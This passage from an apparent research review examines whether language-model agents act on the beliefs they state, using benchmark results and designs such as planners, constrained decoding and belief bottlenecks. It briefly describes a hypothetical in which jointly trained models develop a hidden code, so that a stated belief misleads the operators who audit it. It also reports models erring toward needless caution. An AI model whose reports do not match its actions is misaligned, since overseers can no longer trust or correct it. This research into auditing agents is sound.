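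A decision can also shape the reasoning that follows it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering the activations changed this decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. A belief report that justifies a decision already made in this way would agree with the action and look like the reason for it.

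Some models decide later. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that has to decide whether to intervene. When it answered without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt (an AUROC of 0.997). When it reasoned first, the probe did little better than a text-based predictor until near the end of the reasoning, when the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976.

How to interpret a belief swap depends on whether the model chose its action before it wrote its belief. An experimenter can test this by making the model choose just before it writes its belief and comparing that choice with its final action. If the two usually match and swapping the belief doesn't change the final action, the model may have decided before it wrote the belief. Cui and Lin's student wrote its posterior before its action, but they didn't check whether the dialogue had already determined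 that action.

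## Do general-purpose models act on the beliefs they state?

Most agents run on general-purpose models that nobody has trained to report beliefs. When such a model describes its situation correctly and then acts badly, it may have failed to turn its beliefs into a decision or to carry that decision out. In longer tasks, it may also have misjudged how much to do or whether to act at all. Researchers often call all of these failures the "knowing-doing gap", a term also used in studies of simple gambling tasks. Most of the experiments below compare reports with actions but don't swap beliefs, so they are better at showing where reports and actions differ than why.

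### From a stated decision to an action

In poker, a player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a hand with 50 chips in the pot is risking 10 to win 50. Paying (a "call") breaks even if the player wins one time in six:

pot odds = 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167

In poker, equity is a player's chance of winning. Here equity is the belief, and the pot odds are the switching point between folding and staying in, like the 0.5 in the umbrella example.

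Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had copies of a model play Texas Hold'em against each other. Under some prompts, the model wrote its reasoning, then a labelled line naming its decision, and finally the action for the software to perform. Wang compared the decision with the action, using two methods to identify the decision.

| Model | Mismatch when a program infers the decision from free text | Mismatch when it reads the labelled line |
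|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The free-text program searched for phrases such as "should raise" and "best to call", and took the last one as the model's decision. Suppose a model writes that it should raise, adds that with a weaker hand it would be best to call, and then raises. The program extracts "call" and records a mismatch, although the model did what it had decided. If the program extracts the wrong decision from a quarter of responses, an agent that always follows its decisions will appear to ignore them a quarter of the time. Flash-Lite gives the cleanest comparison, because Haiku's two figures seem to come from runs with different prompts, judging by the sample sizes that the error margins imply.

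However, the low rates provide little evidence about whether models act on their beliefs, because a decision to raise is not a belief about the cards, and a model that has just written "raise" only has to repeat the word to act consistently.

### From beliefs to a decision

Wang tested the earlier step by making the model write its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and copied out the rule. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

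Haiku chose the reference action, which Wang computed from simulated hands, in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. The table divides up the errors that Wang could classify, 653 for Haiku and 466 for DeepSeek.

| Type of error | Haiku | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicted the stated numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

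These contradictions made up 11.3% of all of Haiku's readable decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. Haiku was therefore far more likely to reach the wrong decision from its numbers than to not follow a decision it had stated.

In 217 of its 218 contradictions, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. Wang argues that a model that was just bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions. This argument depends on how often the rule recommends a raise. No action is bolder than raising, so every mistake in those hands looks cautious. A second experiment gives better evidence, because telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku could therefore often apply the rule when it otherwise wouldn't have.

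Overriding the rule may even have been sensible. Pot odds show whether staying in is profitable, but not whether raising is better than calling, and a call with an equity of 0.42 is profitable at those odds. Haiku may have overridden the rule because it was crude, rather than because it ignored its belief about the cards.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, avoided this problem with 1,200 artificial cases that each have one right answer. The agent must go through four rules in order and apply the first one whose condition holds. A history of events determines which conditions hold, and also contains irrelevant facts. The models answered questions about the conditions and made the decision in separate requests.

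| Model | Right action from the history | From the correct facts alone | From the history plus its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

Qwen answered the factual questions almost perfectly and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but it made errors in a fifth of cases when it had to do both at once. Adding its own answers to the prompt removed most of those errors, so it could extract the information but did not reliably use it. Gemma-4-31B, also without reasoning, did not have this weakness and chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time. GPT-6.1's errors came mostly from misreading the history. It had all four conditions right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and its own answers repeated the misreadings.

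In more natural tasks, such as simulated housework and customer service, giving the models the correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for GPT-6.1. Those questions are about things like what the agent is holding and whether its last action worked, which may not determine what it should do next. In 644 household cases, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested JEV, a commercial model that picks from a list of actions without writing anything. Giving it all the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16.3 points. Many errors that follow a correct report may therefore be planning errors, which no report of the facts would have prevented.

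### Deciding how much to do

In *STOCKTAKE*, by Deb and Krishnan (2026), a model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. It sees only noisy signs of six hidden conditions that change over time, including demand, the health of a supplier and congestion at the port. Each week it places an order, can pay for extras such as air freight, and must explain its reasoning in writing.

Some earlier benchmarks compared agents with a planner that had access to the hidden state, so an agent's shortfall reflected both missing information and poor decisions. Deb and Krishnan's planner uses only the figures the agent sees. It updates a posterior for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the cheapest action from a short list. A much simpler rule ignores all signs of the hidden condition and restocks to a fixed level.

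skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of planner)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the planner $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the planner saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. Four models each played 50 such runs.

| Model | Periods of trouble it named | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
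|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named the problem about equally often, but Grok and DeepSeek performed worse on average than a rule that ignored every sign of the problem.

Shortages are a poor measure of whether a model acted on its diagnosis. Goods take at least three weeks to arrive by sea, so a shortage may result from an order placed before the trouble began. Every model had more shortages in the troubled weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed (34% versus 19% for Claude), presumably because severe trouble is easier to notice. A model can also avoid shortages by overspending.

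In individual runs, models both underreacted and overreacted to disruptions. Claude recognised that the port was congested but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, though many were stuck behind the congestion. It ordered nothing, despite having been out of stock for two weeks. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering 80 units, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

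Whether these count as failures to act on a belief depends on how much the belief includes. A model may know that the port is congested without knowing how long that will last. The planner used the true probabilities of each condition starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words, so some of the lost skill may come from poor forecasts.

The detection figures also leave out false alarms. A model that constantly reported disruptions would detect the real ones quickly but waste money responding to the false ones. In the nine runs where Claude did worse than the simple rule, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overreacting to real problems. Deb and Krishnan did not publish the same breakdown for Grok or DeepSeek, where it would matter most.

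### Deciding whether to answer

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and treated declining as correct.

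| What the model saw | Share of responses that committed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two recent prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different company | 3.5% |

Commitment rose by 48 points between the bare question and the full panel, while the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The extra answers had no predictive value. Their Brier score with the full panel was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

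A further experiment, on 24 events, showed that the accuracy of the panel's numbers hardly mattered. Models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal took the technical indicators from another date, the figure was 38.3%, and when every number was false, it was 36.8%. The models had no way of detecting the false numbers, so trusting them was not an error. But since false numbers raised the rate about as much as real ones, the information in the real numbers can't explain the rise. Most of the rise came from three Claude models, while four models never committed and three did so almost every time.

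The 48 points make the contrast between action and belief look clearer than it is. Models stated a probability only when they chose to answer, so the averages compare about 31 answers to the bare question with 257 answers given with the full panel, and don't show how the panel changed any one model's belief. An answer of 52% is also consistent with believing that the outcome is close to a coin toss. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, commitment with the full panel was 7.5%. The prompt also set no penalties for answering or declining, so one cannot calculate a required change rate.

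When the models were asked to judge first whether the question was knowable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models judged 90% of the full-panel questions unknowable. Over the bare and full-panel questions together, they then committed in 0.4% of the cases they had called unknowable. It follows that they committed in roughly nine in ten of the others, so their actions closely matched their judgements. However, as with the labelled line in poker, making the judgement was almost the same as choosing the action, because the option to decline described the outcome as "genuinely unpredictable".

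### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The training examples showed reasoning before the decision. Half of the cases with unknowable answers included a panel of useless figures. Matching cases included a panel that determined the answer, so declining whenever a panel appeared would be wrong in the matching cases.

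On 40 of the original share-price cases, the fine-tuned model never committed, whatever it was shown. Aggarwal then tested other topics, scoring each run by the percentage of unknowable questions it declined minus the percentage of answerable ones it declined, so a model that declines everything scores 0. Six training runs scored 62 to 100 on cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 on sport and 75 to 100 on weather, and none declined an answerable question. The training data included 24 sports cases, but four runs trained without them also scored 83 to 100 on sport.

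In these tests, every unknowable question was about the future and every answerable one was about the present, so a model could have scored well by declining anything about the future. Aggarwal checked whether the model was doing this by using questions that reversed the pattern. The model declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. It declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows.

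The training generalised less well to new response formats. When the format required only a decision and a probability, the models wrote no reasoning. One run then scored 0 on all three subjects, while another scored at least 83 on each. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most failures on unknowable questions were useless web searches, but one run trained without the sports cases gave a probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions.

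This suggests that the model's decision to decline depended on its written reasoning. The evidence is incomplete because the prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they offered a web search. A better test would delete or replace the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same.

### Acting on what other agents know

In *EnactToM*, by Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), two or more agents share a simulated home. Each has private information, is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. Meanwhile, a partner guessed the cabinet, and a third agent put the frame in the wrong one.

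After each attempt, the experimenters asked what the agents believed about each other's knowledge, for example what state one agent thought the fridge was in. The table compares success on those questions with success on the tasks.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions right, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
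| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, the models averaged 45% on the belief questions and about 5% on the tasks. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, though three successes would be rare anyway with success rates this low. On the standard tasks, four of the seven models did better on the tasks than on the belief questions.

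The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks may have widened the gap. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that recent models had failed to complete. This favours tasks that are hard to complete without favouring hard belief questions.

The tasks were physically possible, since agents with access to everyone's private information had completed them. Juneja and colleagues attribute 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding a crucial fact or messaging the wrong partner. But the belief questions came at the end, so an agent may have reported a belief it formed too late to use. Asking just before an agent decides whether to send a message would show more directly whether it failed to act on a belief it already had.

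### Where the failures lie, and whether stronger models share them

| Study | What the models mostly did well | Where they mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Carrying out a stated decision | Haiku: estimating the odds and drawing a decision from them. DeepSeek: estimating the odds |
| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Reading individual facts | Combining scattered facts and choosing the next sub-goal |
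| Deb and Krishnan | Naming the problem | Matching the response to it |
| Aggarwal | Recognising an unknowable question when asked to judge it | Declining without that prompt |
| Juneja and colleagues | Answering questions about beliefs, on hard tasks only | Telling the right partner in time |

Models seldom departed from a statement that named the action to take. They failed to act on a belief more often when they first had to work out what it implied. This fits the earlier finding that editing an encoded belief has more effect when the belief is close to the answer.

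Li, Krishnan and Padman have the broadest evidence on whether stronger models are better at acting on the beliefs they state. It comes from 19,663 situations in which a model answered factual questions and separately chose an action.

| Model | Wrong action after all facts right | Share of all its errors that followed correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.4% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.2% | 81% |
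| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.5% | 85% |

They emphasise the rising share of errors that follow a correct reading, and conclude that stronger systems mainly stop misreading. But that share can rise while both kinds of error become rarer, as happened here. The rate of wrong actions after a correct reading fell by more than two-thirds from the weakest of these models to the strongest. The 10.5% rate for GPT-6.1 is probably an overestimate, because an exact search in three simulated games found that 34%, 64% and 96% of its supposed errors after a correct reading were optimal moves.

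Smolin and Wilder found a similar trend when they worded the same choice in different ways. A bet that wins 2 points if a patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above one third. The same threshold applies to a test when missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability to place a bet. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested.

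Other results don't follow general ability. On Aggarwal's cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version always committed when they saw a panel. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment, models sometimes listed the right option but asked for more information instead of choosing it. This gap ranged from 3.1% to 9.1% across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. In customer service, GPT-6.1 erred towards caution. It wrote back to the customer in 16.7% of the cases where the reference action was to use a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed.

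For models from the second half of 2026, some apparent inconsistency is just scattered error. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when uncertainty calls for intervention. GPT-6 Astra made 92.57% of individual decisions correctly and got all six decisions in a matched group right 65% of the time, close to the 63% expected if its errors were independent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also succeeded in Yin and colleagues' simulated household, which shows that current models can act on what other people believe through a whole task. That setting is easier than EnactToM because a single model directs everyone.

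## Can the link be built into the agent's design?

A model that describes its situation correctly may still fail to work out what the description implies. A designer can give that step to a planner, or use a belief bottleneck, which hides the history from the part of the agent that acts.

### Tilting the model towards the planner

A planner doesn't have to overrule the language model completely. The model writes a belief *b*, and the planner scores each permitted action by its expected utility under *b*. The software then picks an action with probability

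π(*a* | *h*, *b*) ∝ p(*a* | *h*, *b*) × exp(β × score(*a*, *b*))

Here p(*a* | *h*, *b*) is the probability that the language model assigns to action *a* given the history *h* and the belief *b*, and β sets the planner's influence. At β = 0, the model chooses as it would without the planner. At very large β, the best-scoring action gets nearly all the probability, and the model's own probabilities matter only when actions tie for the best score.

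Suppose the household robot is looking for the cup again. It writes probabilities of 0.3 for the kitchen, 0.6 for the study and 0.1 for the bedroom. Finding the cup is worth 1, so each room's score equals its written probability. But the model tends to pick the kitchen whatever it has written, and its probabilities of choosing the three rooms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 5, the weights are 0.7 × e^1.5 = 3.14, 0.2 × e^3 = 4.02 and 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16. Dividing each weight by the total, 7.32, gives the middle row of the table.

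| β | Kitchen | Study | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Now an experimenter swaps the written probabilities of the study and the bedroom, while the model's own preferences stay the same. The planner would go to the bedroom. At β = 20 the robot does so 98% of the time, but at β = 5 it still goes to the kitchen more often than the bedroom (57% against 37%). β therefore controls how strongly the written beliefs affect the robot's actions, and with a small β the effect may be too weak for an operator to rely on.

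### How a decoder enforces the choice

The decoder, the software that picks the model's tokens, has to apply the rule. The simplest method is a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and divides the remaining probabilities by their total.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask that permits the right answer can't make it less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay the same. For example, if the model gives the right room a probability of 0.2 and the permitted rooms total 0.5, masking raises the right room's probability to 0.4. This result doesn't hold if the mask forbids the right answer, because the answer's probability then drops to zero. That can happen when the mask is computed from a mistaken belief.

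Masking one token at a time can also distort the model's preferences among permitted actions. Suppose the model starts its action with "go" 90% of the time and "wait" 10% of the time. After "go", it nearly always continues with "outside", which is forbidden, and continues with "upstairs" only 1% of the time. The decoder permits "go" because "go upstairs" is permitted, and then has to continue with "upstairs". The robot therefore goes upstairs 90% of the time, although the model gave waiting about eleven times the probability of going upstairs (0.1 against 0.009). *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to avoid this by keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted outputs the same as in the original model.

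When the list of actions is short, the decoder can avoid the problem by computing the probability of each complete action before it chooses. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines this probability as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that amount to the same action. The decoder can then apply the rule with β once to the whole list.

There are too many possible multi-step plans to list. *Meta-Ctrl*, a system for household robots by Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), instead multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished plan will meet all the constraints. The constraints cover the plan's format and content. For example, the robot must open the dishwasher before putting a plate in it. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in a simulated home.

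| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Mask for format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Mask for format and content | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Search through permitted plans, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 97.7% | 90.4% |

When the mask enforced only format, the model tended towards the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors and accomplished nothing. A search with no language model did about as well as the masked model, so most of the success came from the constraints on content. The language model added about seven points in the full system, mainly through common sense about which objects to use and in what order.

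Yidou-Weng and colleagues note that on a real robot the guarantee holds only for the state the robot believes it is in. If its camera software reports that a closed dishwasher is open, the decoder will produce a plan that would be valid for an open one. Their system also starts from a single estimated state, so it can't account for the chance that the dishwasher is closed. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines the same kind of mask with a tree search, which weighs the long-run value of each step against the language model's preference for it.

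### Using beliefs to choose what to say

In a conversation, the possible actions are sentences, and no planner can score them all. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, apply the constraint to the content of the sentence instead. The designer supplies a list of facts that may matter. Two small trained networks estimate how likely each fact is to be true and how likely the other speaker is to know it. The software then selects facts according to the purpose of the remark:

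- to gain an advantage, facts that are probably true and that the other speaker probably doesn't know
- to cooperate, facts that are probably true and that the other speaker probably does know

A language model with no extra training turns the selected facts into a reply. In one test, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar away from the container that holds a watch. In another, two speakers with different lists of friends have to find the friend they have in common.

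| Source of the beliefs | Burglar misled (GPT-4.1-nano) | Shared friend found (GPT-4) | Shared friend found (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Random | 59.3% | 75.1% | 33.3% |
| All estimates in the prompt, unselected | Not tested | 76.0% | Not tested |
| BEDA | 73.3% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

An earlier method, MindDial, puts every estimated belief in the prompt. With GPT-4, this helped no more than random beliefs did, while selecting facts by rule, as BEDA does, added several points. This suggests the selection matters, though the two methods may also differ in how well they estimate beliefs. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, however, BEDA found the shared friend slightly less often than the model did without any beliefs.

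The random beliefs are the closest these experiments come to a belief swap. They halved GPT-4o-mini's success, so the selected facts clearly influenced its conversations. But the comparison covers whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether any particular reply changed as the new belief required. BEDA also used the campsite negotiations, where only 74% of its estimates were right, compared with about 90% in the other two tasks. Its agreements were still worth more on average than those of the other methods.

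### Three belief bottlenecks

Three recent designs leave the choice of action to a language model but restrict, to different degrees, what that model can read.

| Design | What updates the belief | Form of the belief | What the acting model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBEL | The same language model, in a separate call | Free text | Instructions and belief |
| Belief-State Engine | A Bayesian program | Probabilities | Task description and belief |
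| Agent-BRACE | A second language model | Claims with confidence labels | Goal, belief and latest observation |

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) calls the model twice per turn. The model first revises its written belief using its last action and the result, then chooses its next action in a second call without seeing the history. The paper tests this on five tasks, including word and number puzzles and customer service, with models that had no special training for it. On the worst-affected task, success was 58% lower for DeepSeek R1 and 17% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than when the same models read the full history.

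They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In a game of guessing a three-character code, the model made 10.8 wrong guesses on average with the bottleneck and 9.7 with the full history. An extra reward for writing correct beliefs lowered the bottleneck average to 9.0. In a programming task where the model had to question a user about what the code should do, the extra reward raised the share of tests passed with the bottleneck from 45.5% to 47.9%, still below the 51.9% with the full history. After training, a bottleneck therefore need not reduce performance much, and it cut memory use by more than half in both tasks.

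One comparison by Lidayan and colleagues shows why hiding the history matters, although they did not swap beliefs. When DeepSeek R1 could see both its written belief and the history, it often ignored the belief and worked everything out again from the history. In a word puzzle, it had already written that the answer had the form S_ART, but then reasoned at length to rediscover where the T belonged.

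*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) keeps the belief outside the language model and requires no training. A program with the exact rules of the environment updates the posterior, and GPT-4o receives only the resulting probabilities.

The main test is a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If the second report agrees, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, and the expected value of opening it rises to 6.7.

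When GPT-4o saw only the latest report, or kept its own belief in words, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games and chose the safe door in 32 of them, with the same counts in each condition. When it was given the posterior, it usually listened first and chose the safe door 38 times. That advantage is uncertain, because in a second run with the same settings it chose the safe door in only 21 of 25 games. An agent that waited for a posterior of 0.97 would be right 97% of the time, so GPT-4o probably still opened some doors too early. On a larger task, attacking a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish from chance.

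One ablation works much like a belief swap. Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped the program from using the reports, so the posterior stayed at 0.5 however much evidence came in. A planner with that belief would keep listening, and GPT-4o did so for an average of 19 of the 20 turns. Its action followed the false belief, as required. They also planned but did not run a version that would show GPT-4o the last few actions and reports alongside the posterior, which would have tested whether it still relied on the posterior when it had an alternative.

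*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two language models. One, the belief model, maintains a list of short claims, such as that the east exit leads to the hallway, and gives each a label from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". The other, the acting model, reads the goal, the claims and the latest observation, then acts. The belief model first learns the format by imitating examples from GPT-5.4 mini. Both models then train together by reinforcement learning. The acting model is rewarded for finishing the task. The belief model's reward also depends on the accuracy of its claims, as judged by a third language model, and on its use of the full range of labels.

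The tasks are text adventures in which the agent explores rooms, finds objects or cooks a meal.

| Version | Average success, Qwen2.5-3B | Average success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model trained on the raw history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model left untrained during reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 56.7% |
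| Plain summary in place of labelled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Singh and colleagues report a drop of about 34 points when a plain summary replaces the labelled claims. But the model that wrote the summaries was also left out of the joint training. The version with summaries scored 11 or 12 points lower than the other version whose belief model was left out, and that gap is a fairer estimate of the value of labelled claims. On the cooking task, the larger Agent-BRACE scored 69.0%, against 75.5% for the model trained on the raw history. Removing the rewards for accurate and up-to-date claims raised its cooking score to 82.0% but lowered its average over all three tasks to 75.3%. Rewarding accurate beliefs evidently doesn't always lead to better actions.

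These ablations show that the quality of the belief model affects success. Singh and colleagues did not edit a claim and check the next action, so their results don't show how often an action follows from what the claims mean.

### What a bottleneck does not guarantee

A bottleneck makes the action depend on the text of the belief, but the acting model may interpret that text differently from a human reader. Suppose two models train together and are rewarded only for finding the cup. They could develop a code in which "the cup is in the study" sends the robot to the kitchen. They would find the cup just as often, but an operator who corrected the report would send the robot to the wrong room. A belief swap would reveal the code, because the action would change in a way that didn't match the new belief.

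Rewards for accurate claims make such an extreme code unlikely, but the labels' meanings can still drift. Early in Agent-BRACE's games, 68% of the claims it labelled "unknown" were true, and later 54% were. An acting model that has learned from experience may treat "unknown" as "more likely than not", which few readers would guess. Singh and colleagues count "unknown" as a probability of zero, so every true claim with that label gets the worst possible Brier score. This probably explains part of the overall score (lower is better), which improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game but never beat the 0.25 that an agent would get by always saying 50%.

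The belief text can also contain things other than beliefs. In a guessing game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "belief" under ABBEL listed the answer to every question it had asked, so the history passed through the bottleneck almost intact. The text ended by stating what to ask about next. A model that acts on this text may be following the recommendation and ignoring the beliefs. For this reason, Agent-BRACE's instructions forbid plans in the belief.

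Agent-BRACE's acting model can also bypass the belief, because it sees the latest observation directly. If the observation describes a key on the table, the model can pick up the key without reading any claim about it. Swapping the claims would then change nothing on that turn, even if the model relies on them when it has to remember where a locked door was. A test of this design should therefore concentrate on turns where the latest observation doesn't determine the action. ABBEL avoids this problem because the observation can affect the action only through the revised belief.

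### Mistakes that spread

When an agent's action depends on its belief, an error in the belief can lead to a wrong action. Lidayan and colleagues give an example from Mastermind, a game of guessing a four-digit code. The code was 4518, and DeepSeek R1 had just guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were right and in place. Together with its earlier belief, this result left three possibilities: 4518, 4527 and 4537. While updating its belief, R1 hallucinated past feedback, concluded that the 7 must be correct, and left out the correct code, listing only 4527 and 4537.

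From then on, the model that chose the guesses had no access to the earlier feedback that would have shown the mistake. It could recover only when later results contradicted the belief, after wasting some of its turns. With the full history, it could have checked that feedback at any point. The separation makes a belief easy to audit but removes this chance to correct it.

Keeping the belief in a Bayesian program prevents invented memories, but the program needs the right model of the world. The Belief-State Engine's model has to specify how each action changes the hidden state and how likely each observation is in every state. If the model is wrong, the program will consistently compute the wrong posterior.

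### Tasks without a list of actions

An explicit planner also needs to know which actions are possible and how good their outcomes are. Cui and Lin's teacher could list all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 splits of the campsite packages, and the rules of the game fixed the value of each package. An agent that edits software or answers a complaint has an unlimited number of possible edits or replies, and nobody has assigned them values.

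An incomplete list of conditions for actions can also do harm. Meta-Ctrl could read 82% of these conditions from the task descriptions in one simulator but only 24% in another. It filled the gap with general rules about what can be done with each kind of object, but these rules rejected 17% of the reference plans known to work.

An agent that mainly needs information can choose actions without assigning utilities to outcomes. *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a structured belief outside the model and chooses the action it predicts will reduce uncertainty most. This method only suits the part of a task in which the agent is still gathering information.

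### When acting on the belief makes decisions worse

Even with a complete list of actions and correct utilities, forcing an agent to act on its written belief can make its decisions worse. Sun and colleagues divide the total loss into a belief loss and an optimisation residual, which is the part that comes from not taking the action the report implies. A planner removes the residual and leaves the belief loss. It therefore helps if the residual is positive on average, but hurts if the residual is negative, because it discards whatever better information the agent was acting on.

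If the robot's written belief is calibrated, the cup is in the study 60% of the time when the robot writes 0.6 for that room. The robot then finds the cup at the first attempt in 34% of cases at β = 0 and 60% at β = 20. But the model's habit of choosing the kitchen may reflect something it picked up from the history and failed to report. If the cup is actually in the kitchen 70% of the time, in the study 20% and in the bedroom 10%, first-attempt success falls from 54% at β = 0 to 20% at β = 20. Setting β = 5 gives 46% in the first case and 41% in the second. Compared with β = 20, it limits the damage from a bad report but weakens the link between report and action.

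Cui and Lin's prompted 70-billion-parameter model resembles the second case. It made a readable offer on 679 turns, and only 31.1% of those offers were the best split under the ranking it most often named. Some of the others may have been equally good, but a planner would still have replaced many of them. The replacements would have been based on the model's poor beliefs about its opponent, even though its own offers were already fairly similar to the human ones.

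A developer can check for this before building in the link. For a set of past decisions with known outcomes, the planner can compute what the agent would have chosen if it had acted on its written beliefs, and the developer can compare those choices with the ones the agent made. If the agent's own choices were better, the developer should improve its reports before forcing it to act on them.

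## Can training create the link?

A planner or a belief bottleneck forces an agent to act on its belief. A developer can instead let the model see the whole history and try to train it to act on the belief it has written, even though it could ignore it. The simplest hope is that training either beliefs or actions will also improve the other, so that a model with better beliefs will also act better.

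### Training statements and actions separately

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of questions for *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. One question in each pair asks for the model's view, and the other puts the model in a situation where it has to act. In one pair, the first question asks whether all children should have to finish their education before starting work. The second makes the model a school careers counsellor who can either encourage a struggling student to finish or help him find early employment. Most pairs concern opinions and values rather than beliefs about facts, so the results apply to belief reports only by analogy.

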